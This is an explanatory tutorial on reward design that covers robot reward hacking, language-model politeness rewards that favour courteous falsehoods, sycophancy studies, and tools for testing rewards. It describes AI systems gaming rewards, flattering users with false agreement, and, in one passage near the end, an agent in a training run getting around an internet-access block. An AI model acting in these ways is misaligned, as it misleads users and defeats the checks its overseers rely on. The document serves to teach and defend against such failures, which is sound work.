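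A reward used to train a robot arm shows how partial success can be misranked. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) tried to train an arm to stack one Lego brick on another. To help it learn to lift the brick, they rewarded it for the height of the brick's underside. The arm flipped the brick over, which put the underside on top. A flipped brick is no closer to being stacked, but it earned more than an untouched brick and about as much as one lifted slightly. If the reward had used the height of the brick's centre, flipping it would have earned almost nothing, although standing it on end might still have earned a little. The designers could have found the problem before training by listing "flipped brick" as a degenerate policy and scoring it.

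### Shorter reward lists and firm limits

Rudin and colleagues used nine reward terms, none of which specified a gait. Two rewarded the robot for following commands, one encouraged longer steps, and the others penalised unwanted movement, effort and collisions. Using 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, they trained a policy for rough ground in under 20 minutes. Training this quickly makes it practical to run several seeds and watch what each one learns. The policies always settled on a trot, but often with a dragging leg or a body that was too high or too low. The researchers had to adjust the reward weights before they could use a policy on the real robot. The two-legged robot Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

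*Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) uses an even shorter list of reward terms and also lets the gait emerge from training. One term penalises the absolute value of the work done at the joints. Mechanical work is negative when a joint resists the motion, so without the absolute value a robot could turn the penalty into a reward by exploiting errors in how the simulator handles contact.

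*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) uses a simple list of reward terms that still needed a repair. One group of terms is for following the commanded speed, and the other is for avoiding behaviour that ends the episode. A robot trained from scratch on difficult ground tended to halt in front of obstacles, because stopping was safer than risking a fall. The shape of the speed reward can make this worse. Rudin and colleagues, for instance, reward speed tracking by exp(−error²/0.25). With a command of 1 metre per second, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.02, whereas speeding up from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.16, so a stopped robot gains little from starting to move. The repair in *Light-Loco-Parkour* is a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command.

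Other researchers replace some penalties with limits. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", argues that a policy trained on a weighted sum is a compromise among its terms and may not respect a limit in every situation. It instead cuts off future reward with some probability whenever the robot breaks a limit, such as a maximum torque. Suppose a robot breaks the limit at every step and each violation reduces all later reward by 10%. With w = 1, a trot that does this is worth about 8 instead of 900, so training strongly favors a gentler one.

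The method favors violations when the remaining reward is negative. A shuffle that breaks the limit at every step has a return of about −1.8 instead of −200. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies this problem in rewards that combine limits with penalties. By breaking a limit, a robot can both gain speed and reduce its penalty for wasted power. The remedy is to make every term non-negative, replacing penalties for jerky, wasteful movement with a bounded reward for smooth, efficient movement.

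In the example, the designer could use speed + exp(−effort) as the reward. The returns would be about 2,049 for trotting, 1,000 for standing, 907 for shuffling and 35 for falling. Falling correctly ranks last, but shuffling still ranks below standing. To fix that, the designer would have to multiply exp(−effort) by less than about 0.76, so making every term positive doesn't remove the need to choose the weights.

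### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and people can choose among the resulting policies. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task, and ask it for six reward functions. They train a policy on each one, and a person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 receives these choices, along with records of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes six more reward functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best policy overall. The process takes 49 comparisons by the researchers' count and less than a day on one powerful graphics processor.

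In this procedure, people judge the policies that the learner actually returned. If one of the rewards makes the robot stand still, they can see that in the video and reject the reward without reading its code. But they can only choose among the six videos, which may all be poor.

In tests on nine simulated tasks, the method matched or beat older ways of learning from comparisons while asking less than a thirtieth as many questions. A program answered those questions by consulting the true score, so it never made a mistake. For every method, the researchers reported the best of five experiments, so a designer can't tell from the results what to expect from a single attempt. They repeated five of the tasks with real people answering instead of the program, and added a task with no obvious score, making a humanoid jump like a person. The trained humanoid bent both legs and jumped stably, and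 a clear majority of viewers preferred it to one trained without the feedback loop.

Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, use comparisons to choose a gait for a small four-legged robot. They first train one policy that can follow many rewards, each described by five numbers for speed, body pitch and type of gait. When a user asks for something like a "happy" walk, GPT-4 proposes several sets of numbers and the user ranks the resulting gaits. An algorithm estimates the numbers that best fit the ranking. Since the policy has already learned the gaits, the robot can change its walk without further training.

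In simulation, the combined method had an average squared error of 0.223 across five moods, measured against an expert's settings. The error was 0.455 when the user ranked random gaits and 0.821 when the language model chose the numbers by itself. Ranking as few as four gaits was enough for good results. In user studies, people preferred the combined method's gaits to those from competing methods 76% of the time.

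Clark and colleagues get more data from each ranking by assuming that a user who prefers one clip also prefers every short segment of it to every segment of the other. This is reasonable for a steady gait. It would mislead a designer comparing safe shuffling with a fast trot that ends in a fall, because every good stride before the fall would count as worse than shuffling. The researchers avoid most of this problem by choosing among gaits the robot can already perform.

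### When the reward is right but the robot still falls

All these returns come from simulators, and the policy that ranks first in simulation may not rank first on a real robot. Hwangbo and colleagues tested this by training two more policies with the same procedure but simpler models of the robot's motors. One model assumed perfect motors, and the other used equations that the team had spent more than a week tuning. On the real robot, neither policy could take a step without falling. The policy that worked was trained in a simulator that used a neural network to model the motors, which the network had learned to do from measurements.

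Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, the company's documentation for its humanoid legs, reports that changes to the reward did not produce a walking policy usable on hardware. The policy became usable only after engineers made the simulated motors, timing and sensor readings more like the real ones. This is one company's account of its own robot, but it agrees with Hwangbo and colleagues' experiment. If a robot trots in simulation and falls in the laboratory, the designer should compare the simulated and measured motor behaviour before changing the reward, because a new penalty may only teach the robot to move less.

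## Worked example: fine-tuning a language model to be polite

Failure is harder to spot in a language model learning to be polite than in a robot that falls over, because a friendly reply may be false or may not answer the question. People who rate replies can overlook such failures, and a reward model trained on their ratings will then fail to penalize them.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that they think it is Sydney. The table lists five replies a model might learn to give, from best to worst.

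| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct and courteous | Many people think so, but it's actually Canberra. |
| Correct but blunt | No. Canberra. |
| Courteous admission of ignorance | I'm sorry, I'm not sure. An atlas would settle it. |
| Stock phrase | Thank you for such an interesting question! |
| Courteous falsehood | Yes, well remembered, it's Sydney! |

Most people would rank the courteous correction first and, on a question of fact, the falsehood last, but they would disagree more about the replies in between. A pharmacist checking a dose wants the right number, whatever the tone. Someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis may prefer a kind "I don't know, but your doctor will" to a curt survival rate. Bluntness may also matter more with some users than with others. *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) mentions the worry that children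 could learn rudeness from assistants that encourage curt speech.

The falsehood isn't always the worst reply either. If the user has shared a poem, some people would think a little undeserved praise is kinder than an empty reply. A designer may therefore need different rankings for different uses, but the order in the table is reasonable for factual questions.

### Weighing politeness against accuracy

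Suppose the designer scores each reply for politeness between 0 and 1, and for accuracy as 1 if it contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A simple reward is

w · politeness + (1 − w) · accuracy

where w is the weight on politeness. In the table, the courteous correction scores 0.9 for politeness because contradicting people is slightly less polite than agreeing with them.

| Reply | Politeness | Accuracy | Reward, w = 0.3 | Reward, w = 0.7 |
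|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and courteous | 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Correct but blunt | 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Admission of ignorance | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Stock phrase | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Courteous falsehood | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The blunt correct reply scores 0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w and the courteous falsehood scores w, so the falsehood scores higher once w exceeds 1/1.8, or about 0.56. The courteous correction scores 1 − 0.1w, which is higher than the falsehood's score until w reaches about 0.91. A designer who checked only the top-ranked reply would accept any weight up to about 0.91, although above about 0.56 the reward ranks the courteous falsehood above the blunt correct reply.

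This matters when the model rarely produces the best reply. Suppose the reference model answers such questions bluntly and correctly 60% of the time, agrees with the user's mistake 30%, admits ignorance 5%, gives a stock phrase 4.9%, and corrects the user courteously 0.1%. With w = 0.7 and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy agrees with the mistake 70% of the time, answers bluntly and correctly 10%, and corrects the user courteously 2%.

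Lowering w puts the blunt truth above the falsehood, but it does not correct the rank of admitting ignorance. That answer scores 0.9w, while the stock phrase and the falsehood both score w, so it ranks below both whenever w is positive. No value of w gives the designer's ranking, because neither measure distinguishes a false claim from no claim.

### Counting politeness only when the answer is right

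The designer could refuse to reward politeness in a wrong answer:

accuracy × [(1 − w) + w · politeness]

Correct replies score the same as before, and everything else scores zero. The blunt truth now scores higher than the falsehood at every weight below 1. But admitting ignorance scores zero, the same as a falsehood, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting it, as it does under the usual benchmark scoring.

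The weight still matters. At w = 0.7, a blunt correct reply scores 0.44 and a courteous correct reply scores 0.93, so a model that is always courteous but wrong half the time averages 0.465, more than one that is always blunt and always right. The two models score equally if the courteous one is right 47% of the time (0.44/0.93). At w = 0.2, that threshold rises to 86% (0.84/0.98), although the order of the five replies hasn't changed.

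The designer can repair the reward by giving an admission of ignorance its own value, between zero and the score for the blunt truth. The reward in the last column of the next table also subtracts 2 points for a falsehood.

| Reply | Accurate only, w = 0.7 | Accurate only, w = 0.2 | Admission worth 0.3 | Falsehood also costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and courteous | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
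| Correct but blunt | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Admission of ignorance | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stock phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Courteous falsehood | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If admitting ignorance has a reward of 0.3 and falsehoods have no penalty, a courteous answer has the higher expected reward once its chance of being right exceeds 0.3/0.98, or 31%. The penalty raises that threshold to 2.3/2.98, or 77%. It also gives the stock phrase a higher reward than the falsehood, which completes the designer's ranking. As with other abstention penalties, a model that is often wrong early in training may learn to admit ignorance about everything.

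Under the final reward and the same KL penalty, the best policy for the reference model described above gives the blunt truth 99% of the time. It no longer agrees with the user's mistake, but it isn't polite. The courteous correction becomes the most likely reply only if β falls below about 0.022 or the designer first trains the model on examples of courteous corrections.

The reward also needs a grader that can distinguish an admission of ignorance from a stock phrase. If the grader accepts "What a fascinating question, there is so much to consider!" as an admission, the model can get a reward of 0.3 on any question without telling the user to look elsewhere.

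### Early experiments with rewards for style

Niu and Bansal trained a dialogue model on lines from film scripts and rewarded it for politeness. The reward for each reply the model sampled was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was polite, minus 0.5. The classifier had been trained on requests written by Wikipedia editors and users of a question-and-answer site. The dialogue model also had a second training objective, which was to imitate the next line in the script.

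For comparison, they built a system that could only choose from ten polite sentences, such as "thanks.", "no problem." and "can you clarify?". Two people gave each system's replies to 300 pieces of dialogue a score from 1 to 5 for politeness and another for quality (how well the reply fitted the conversation). The last column gives the average score from the classifier.

| System | Politeness | Quality | Classifier score |
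|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue model | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Trained on the politeness reward | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

The stock phrases had the highest politeness and the lowest quality of the six systems in the study. Judged by the reward alone, they are far better than the model trained on it. The trained model probably avoided them partly because it also had to imitate real dialogue, and the fixed subtraction of 0.5 may have helped too. Niu and Bansal also tried subtracting the score of the model's own most likely reply instead, so a sampled reply got a positive reward only if it was politer than the most likely one, but this made the replies worse. Niu and Bansal suspect that pushing for maximum politeness like this usually leads to a few very generic sentences.

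The classifier had faults that a stronger learner could exploit. It gave the line "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of 0.10, so training on its scores would reward a model for avoiding bad news. The quality ratings also don't measure truth, since a line in a film script is seldom true or false.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's choices instead. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue short extracts from books. Labellers picked the continuation with the most positive sentiment from each set of four. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, then used it to fine-tune GPT-2 with reinforcement learning. People preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time. Using 20,000 choices improved the results only slightly,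 with people preferring them to the results from 5,000 choices by 52% to 48%.

The labellers judged only style. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and describe it as part of the definition of the task. But the penalty only keeps the model close to what it would have written without fine-tuning, whether that was true or false. Truth turned out to be harder to judge than tone. In experiments on summarising articles, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and collected 60,000 choices. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, possibly because some labellers took copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

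### Reward models that favour a pleasant tone

A reward model can favour a positive tone even when its designers wanted something else. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied an open 435-million-parameter reward model trained partly on 160,800 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. A language model labelled the replies for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Harmlessness added the most, as intended, but eloquence and positive sentiment were also among the largest contributors.

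They then had another language model rewrite about 1,600 pairs, changing the tone and keeping the meaning. The reward model had agreed with people's choices on 74% of pairs, and on the rewritten ones it agreed on 71%. When the rewriting made the reply that people preferred less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to disagreeing with them rose by a factor of 1.13. When it made the other reply more positive, the factor was 1.12. (The article's text has "chosen" in both cases, but its notation refers to the rejected reply in the second.)

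These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 raises a 10% chance of a switch to only about 11%. The reward model is also small and old by current standards, and Revel and colleagues warn that some feature labels may be unstable. But training can magnify a small bias. If a cheerful tone adds 0.1 to the reward and β is 0.03, the penalised objective multiplies the odds of a cheerful reply by 28.

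OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI later pointed to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its tests before release had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new model.

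The politeness reward shows how adding a reasonable term can do this. At w = 0.5, the reward is 0.5 · politeness + 0.5 · accuracy, which ranks the blunt truth (0.6) above the courteous falsehood (0.5). Now suppose user ratings add another 0.2 · politeness. The blunt truth then scores 0.64 and the falsehood 0.70. The designer hasn't touched the accuracy term, but its share of the total has shrunk enough to reverse the order. (These weights are illustrative and not OpenAI's.)

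Users may reward agreement without meaning to reward falsehood. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* points out that assuming the user is right makes a reply seem more helpful. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees.

### Warmth training without a reward

In the cases so far, the reward favoured the wrong replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a similar harm in an experiment with no reward. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping every fact. They then trained five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites.

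They tested each model before and after training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When users stated a false belief, as in the Sydney example, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. That gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

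The 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, includes some of the models' answers. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologised for a mix-up that had never happened, told the user that they were absolutely right, and named John Swinney. Alex Salmond was the leader who resigned, and Swinney succeeded him.

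Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models still did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on one of them. Warm replies were shorter on average, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

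The researchers suggest that the models picked up the connection from human writing. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other, so warm language and accommodating behaviour appear together in the text that models learn from. Training a model to produce more of one may therefore produce more of the other. The original models seem to contain this link before any further training. When the researchers instructed three of them to be warm, without training them to be, errors also tended to rise, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than after training.

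### Telling the two causes apart

Fine-tuning can produce polite but false answers either because the reward ranks false answers too high or because politeness and error occur together in the reference model's outputs. These two causes need different remedies.

Suppose half of a reference model's replies are courteous and half are blunt. If 70% of the courteous replies and 90% of the blunt ones are correct, the model's overall accuracy is 80%. The designer gives every courteous reply a reward of 1 and every blunt reply a reward of 0. If training removes the blunt replies and keeps the courteous ones in their original proportions, accuracy falls to 70%. The reward is the same for correct and incorrect courteous replies, so the reference model determines how often each appears.

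With the weighted sum at w = 0.7, accuracy can fall even if the reference model is equally accurate in both tones. On questions where the model can't correct the user politely, it gets a higher reward for a polite false answer than for a blunt true one.

The designer can test for each cause before training. To check the ranking, they can use the draft reward to score pairs of blunt truths and courteous falsehoods, and count how often the falsehood scores higher. To check the reference model, they can ask it questions with known answers, with and without an instruction to be warm, and see whether it makes more errors with the instruction. The second check may miss some of the harm, since instructions had weaker effects than training in the warmth study.

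If only the first test fails, changing the weights may be enough. If only the second fails, the reward needs an accuracy term strong enough to counteract the model's habits. The final reward in the earlier table would do this on questions that the grader can check, since it gives a courteous true answer almost 3 points more than a courteous false one. It is less clear whether the improvement would carry over to questions without a checkable answer, such as whether to leave a job. The warmth study didn't test rewards of this kind, and its researchers accept that more sophisticated training may balance warmth and accuracy better.

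### Examples that separate tone from truth

A designer who learns the reward from people's choices has to make sure that the choices determine w, the weight on politeness. Many comparisons leave a wide range of weights possible. Preferring a courteous truth to a blunt one only requires w to be above zero, and preferring a courteous truth to a courteous falsehood only requires it to be below 0.91. Preferring a blunt truth to a courteous falsehood requires w to be below 0.56, but a data set may contain few comparisons of this kind if its replies come from a model that is usually both polite and right.

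The designer can create these comparisons on purpose. The preprint of the warmth study includes the instructions that GPT-4o followed to make a reply warmer or colder without changing its facts. Applying both sets of instructions to a correct answer and a wrong one gives four replies, one for each combination of tone and correctness. Revel and colleagues similarly recommend labelling the features of each reply so that designers can balance tone across the values they want the reward model to learn. Neither group trained a reward model on such pairs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

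Rewriting correct answers in a warm tone is not enough alone. The warmth study did roughly that, and errors rose. Its conversations were a general sample, so the models may have seen few examples of warmly telling users they were mistaken. A designer would want many such examples, especially with sad or anxious users.

People's time for labelling is limited, and Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose a way to decide where to spend it. For each prompt they sample several replies and measure how far the reward and the starting model disagree about each one:

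conflict = | (r − mean r) / sd r − (ln π − mean ln π) / sd ln π |

Here r is the reward, π is the starting model's probability of the reply, and the means and standard deviations (sd) are over the sampled replies. Conflict is high for likely replies with low rewards and for unlikely replies with high rewards. People give feedback on the prompts with the most conflict, which improves the reward model.

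In an experiment on helpfulness, a stronger reward model gave feedback in place of people. Ordinary training led to an average quality score of −2.32. Extra feedback raised the score to 1.03 when it was given on randomly chosen replies, and to 3.36 when the same amount was given on high-conflict replies. When GPT-4o gave the feedback instead, the score for the high-conflict method was 3.31.

Liu and colleagues did not study politeness, but their measure should detect some of its problems. If the starting model often gives blunt truths and the reward function gives them low scores, those replies have high conflict, and a person can point out that they deserve higher scores. The measure is less likely to detect warm falsehoods that the starting model already tends to produce, because they have both a high reward and a high probability under the model, and so low conflict. The method treats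 low conflict as low-risk because it assumes that the starting model is good, which the warmth study gives some reason to doubt.

### Feedback on individual words

A single score for a whole reply doesn't tell the learner which part was wrong. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, replace it with a reward model that writes text. When it reads a reply that people rejected, it learns to write the one they preferred, and when it reads a preferred reply, it learns to repeat it. During reinforcement learning, each word of the language model's reply earns 1 point until the reward model's version first differs. After that, a word loses 1 point if the reward model would have written something else there, and earns nothing otherwise. (Strictly, the scores go to tokens, which can be parts of words.)

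Zhou and colleagues tested this on a problem similar to the stock phrase, in which models trained to be safe can learn to refuse everything. With an ordinary reward model, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model's usefulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With word-by-word feedback it fell only to −4.03, and the model was also safer, beating the starting model in 81% of comparisons, against 60% with the ordinary reward model. When the researchers added up the same word scores and gave the total at the end of the reply, usefulness fell to −8.22, so much of the benefit came from showing the model where the reply went wrong. Other models judged the replies in these tests, and the researchers did not try the method on politeness.

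Word-by-word feedback would make a polite, true reply easier to learn, but it has a serious weakness, because it would not stop a polite falsehood from scoring above a blunt truth. If the learner writes "Thank you for asking. The capital of Australia is Sydney." and the reward model would have changed only "Sydney" to "Canberra", the first nine words earn a point each and "Sydney" loses one. The learner can see exactly which word to change, but the false reply still earns 8 points. If the reward model prefers polite replies and rewrites "No. Canberra." from the first word, that true reply scores below zero.

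### A minimum level of accuracy

The designer can also stop looking for the right weight and set a limit, such as making replies as polite as possible provided at least 95% of answers are correct. A single reward generally can't express a threshold like this, but a training algorithm can adjust the reward as it goes. It uses

politeness + λ · accuracy

and raises λ whenever measured accuracy is below 95%. Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into the weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + λ), so the blunt truth beats the courteous falsehood once λ is above 0.8. If the reference model tends to be wrong when it is polite, λ will rise further to compensate. The limit therefore works against both causes of courteous falsehoods, as long as the grader can measure accuracy.

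A designer who wanted to leave room for admissions of ignorance might instead require that at most 5% of replies contain a falsehood. But if a model answered every question with the same polite stock phrase, its replies would contain no falsehoods and have the highest possible politeness. The designer would need a second limit, such as a minimum share of questions that the model answers correctly.

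An average can also hide errors that affect only a few users. Suppose 5% of messages come from people who are upset and state a false belief. A model that agreed with all of them and answered everyone else correctly would be right 95% of the time and pass. The warm models did worst on messages like these, so the designer should set a separate minimum accuracy for them.

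## Testing the reward and revising it as the learner improves

A designer who has ranked the likely outcomes and drafted a reward can compare the two before training a policy. The designer calculates each outcome's expected return under the draft, then checks that the returns put every pair of outcomes in the same order as the human ranking. This takes far less time than training, and it catches mistakes such as giving a crash a higher return than staying parked.

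### Counting the pairs a reward gets right

Muslimani and colleagues turn this check into a single number, the **Trajectory Alignment Coefficient**. Let P be the number of pairs that people and the reward rank in the same order, and Q the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ the pairs that only people tie. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

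It is 1 if people and the reward agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

Their example uses the earlier driving returns to rank four outcomes: a safe drive, staying parked, a crash, and a risky policy that crashes on one trip in ten. The reward ranks the risky policy above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the reward had tied the risky policy with staying parked, the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

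Of the two delivery rewards at the start, Reward 1 has a coefficient of 1. Reward 2 gets three pairs right and three wrong, so its coefficient is 0, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

The coefficient has two weaknesses. It counts every pair equally, so the driving reward would also have scored 0.67 if its only mistake had been to swap two outcomes that hardly differ. It also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Adding a second, worse crash that both rankings put last would raise the coefficient to 0.8 (nine pairs right and one wrong) without improving the reward. A designer should therefore read the reversed pairs as well as the score.

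Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The task was the small grid with food and water, where the objective is to spend as few steps hungry as possible. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two finished rewards. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart of the two rankings. They also found the work less demanding. Some participants disliked having the coefficient alone, because it didn't show which runs the reward ranked differently from the expert.

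Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 other practitioners to set all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns of paired runs and which run an expert preferred, and six people could also see the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for policies trained on the other five people's rewards.

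The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants with the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of it. For each pair, the loss is

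1 − tanh[α(G₁ − G₂)]

where G₁ is the return of the run that people preferred, G₂ is the return of the other, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. If α = 1 and the model misranks a pair by 10 points, the loss is about 2, whereas the usual loss for learning from comparisons would be about 10. One mislabelled pair therefore has less influence. In three standard simulated tasks, the new loss did as well as the usual one or better.

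### Comparing a draft with a trusted reward

A designer may have a trusted reward that is too slow or expensive to use in training, and want to know whether a simpler one could replace it. Comparing the two on a list of outcomes could miss an outcome that training later finds. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines ways to measure the distance between two rewards across all policies.

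Their method first replaces each reward with a standard form, so that shaping and other changes that preserve the ranking make no difference. One such form is

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return from situation s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is the advantage of action a over that policy. The method then divides the standard form by its overall size, which removes any difference in scale, and measures the distance between the two results.

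In the delivery robot's round trip, for example, if the fixed policy picks roads at random, each road's advantage is half the difference between the two rewards for that leg. The table compares the rewards calculated earlier with two drafts. Size and distance are measured by the square root of the sum of squares, so the largest possible distance is 2.

| Reward | Out, main road | Out, lane | Back, main road | Back, lane | Distance |
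|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1 | −1 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Draft A | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Draft B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.59 |

Draft A's numbers are very different from the trusted ones, but they rank the four round trips in the same order. Draft B ranks the same trip first but swaps the middle two.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between two rewards limits how much a learner can lose under one reward by training on the other. Their limit covers every pair of policies, whereas an earlier measure, EPIC, came with a limit only for optimal policies. However, unlike the STARC distances, EPIC doesn't require knowledge of how actions change the environment.

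A designer can't use either measure to check whether the trusted reward is right. In most projects nobody has a reward they trust that much, so the coefficient is the more useful first test. A distance is helpful later for measuring how much a revision changed the reward.

### Watching the objective during training

During training, the designer needs to track both the training reward and their own objective. The learner is trained to raise the reward, so a rise in it is weak evidence of success. The designer should regularly measure the objective using something the learner doesn't train on, such as people's judgements of a few dozen complete episodes. If the training reward keeps rising while the objective falls, the learner is reward hacking.

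The designer should also decide in advance which results will stop the run and who can stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

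### Rewards that suit only one learner

Designers usually respond to a bad policy by adjusting the reward and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This approach risks overfitting the reward to the learner used during design.

The researchers first measured this in the food-and-water grid. They trained the same kind of learner on 5,196 rewards, once with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and each time ranked the rewards by how long the animal went without hunger. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One reward led to at least 86,000 steps without hunger over training at γ = 0.8 and at most about 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

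Some of this is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change how a reward ranks policies. But the correlation was also low (0.11) when the researchers changed only the learning rate, which doesn't affect the ranking. They also trained four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards, and the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could in the grid. The experts chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Only 14 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was right for every placement of the food and water. Most of the failures went unnoticed because the rewards worked when the food and water were close together.

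Twenty-two of the experts had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in at least the easy placements. Fifteen of these twenty-two had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

People most often got rewards wrong because they judged each situation separately. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though each number seems reasonable.

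A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. If the animal doesn't become thirsty on the way there, it earns about 2.7 on that leg, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the way back, when it is thirsty. The round trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step, whereas staying at the water earns 0.3 a step. Calculating the score of the degenerate policy "drink for ever" would have revealed the problem before any training.

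Designers sometimes have good reason to fit a training reward to one learner, such as making up for that learner's weakness. This causes trouble when they change the learner but keep the reward, or when they use the reward to compare algorithms. An easy precaution is to train on the final reward again with another learning rate and another algorithm, and in a harder version of the task. If performance drops sharply, the designer should record which learner the reward was for, or look for a more robust reward.

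### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate part of the revision. Their method keeps the designer's reward and adds a correction g, which a neural network learns:

new reward = original reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and asks people whether they prefer that policy's runs or those of a reference policy, such as an older controller or a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then fits g to all the preferences collected so far.

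The network can correct a misranked pair by lowering the return of the worse run or raising that of the better one. The method favours lowering the worse run's return, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour. It also discourages changes to the returns of runs in pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. Both effects weaken as preferences accumulate.

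With Reward 2 from the delivery example, the policy the learner ends up with can depend on the reference policy. Reward 2 gives 8 for a broken parcel, 5 for waiting and 1 for late delivery. Suppose the learner can't find prompt delivery and returns the highest-scoring of the other three policies. If the reference policy delivers late, people prefer it to breaking parcels, so the method lowers the return for breakage below 1. The learner then waits in the depot. People prefer late delivery to that too, and after a second correction the learner delivers late. But if the reference policy waits, both policies wait after the first correction, so people never compare waiting with late delivery, which they would prefer.

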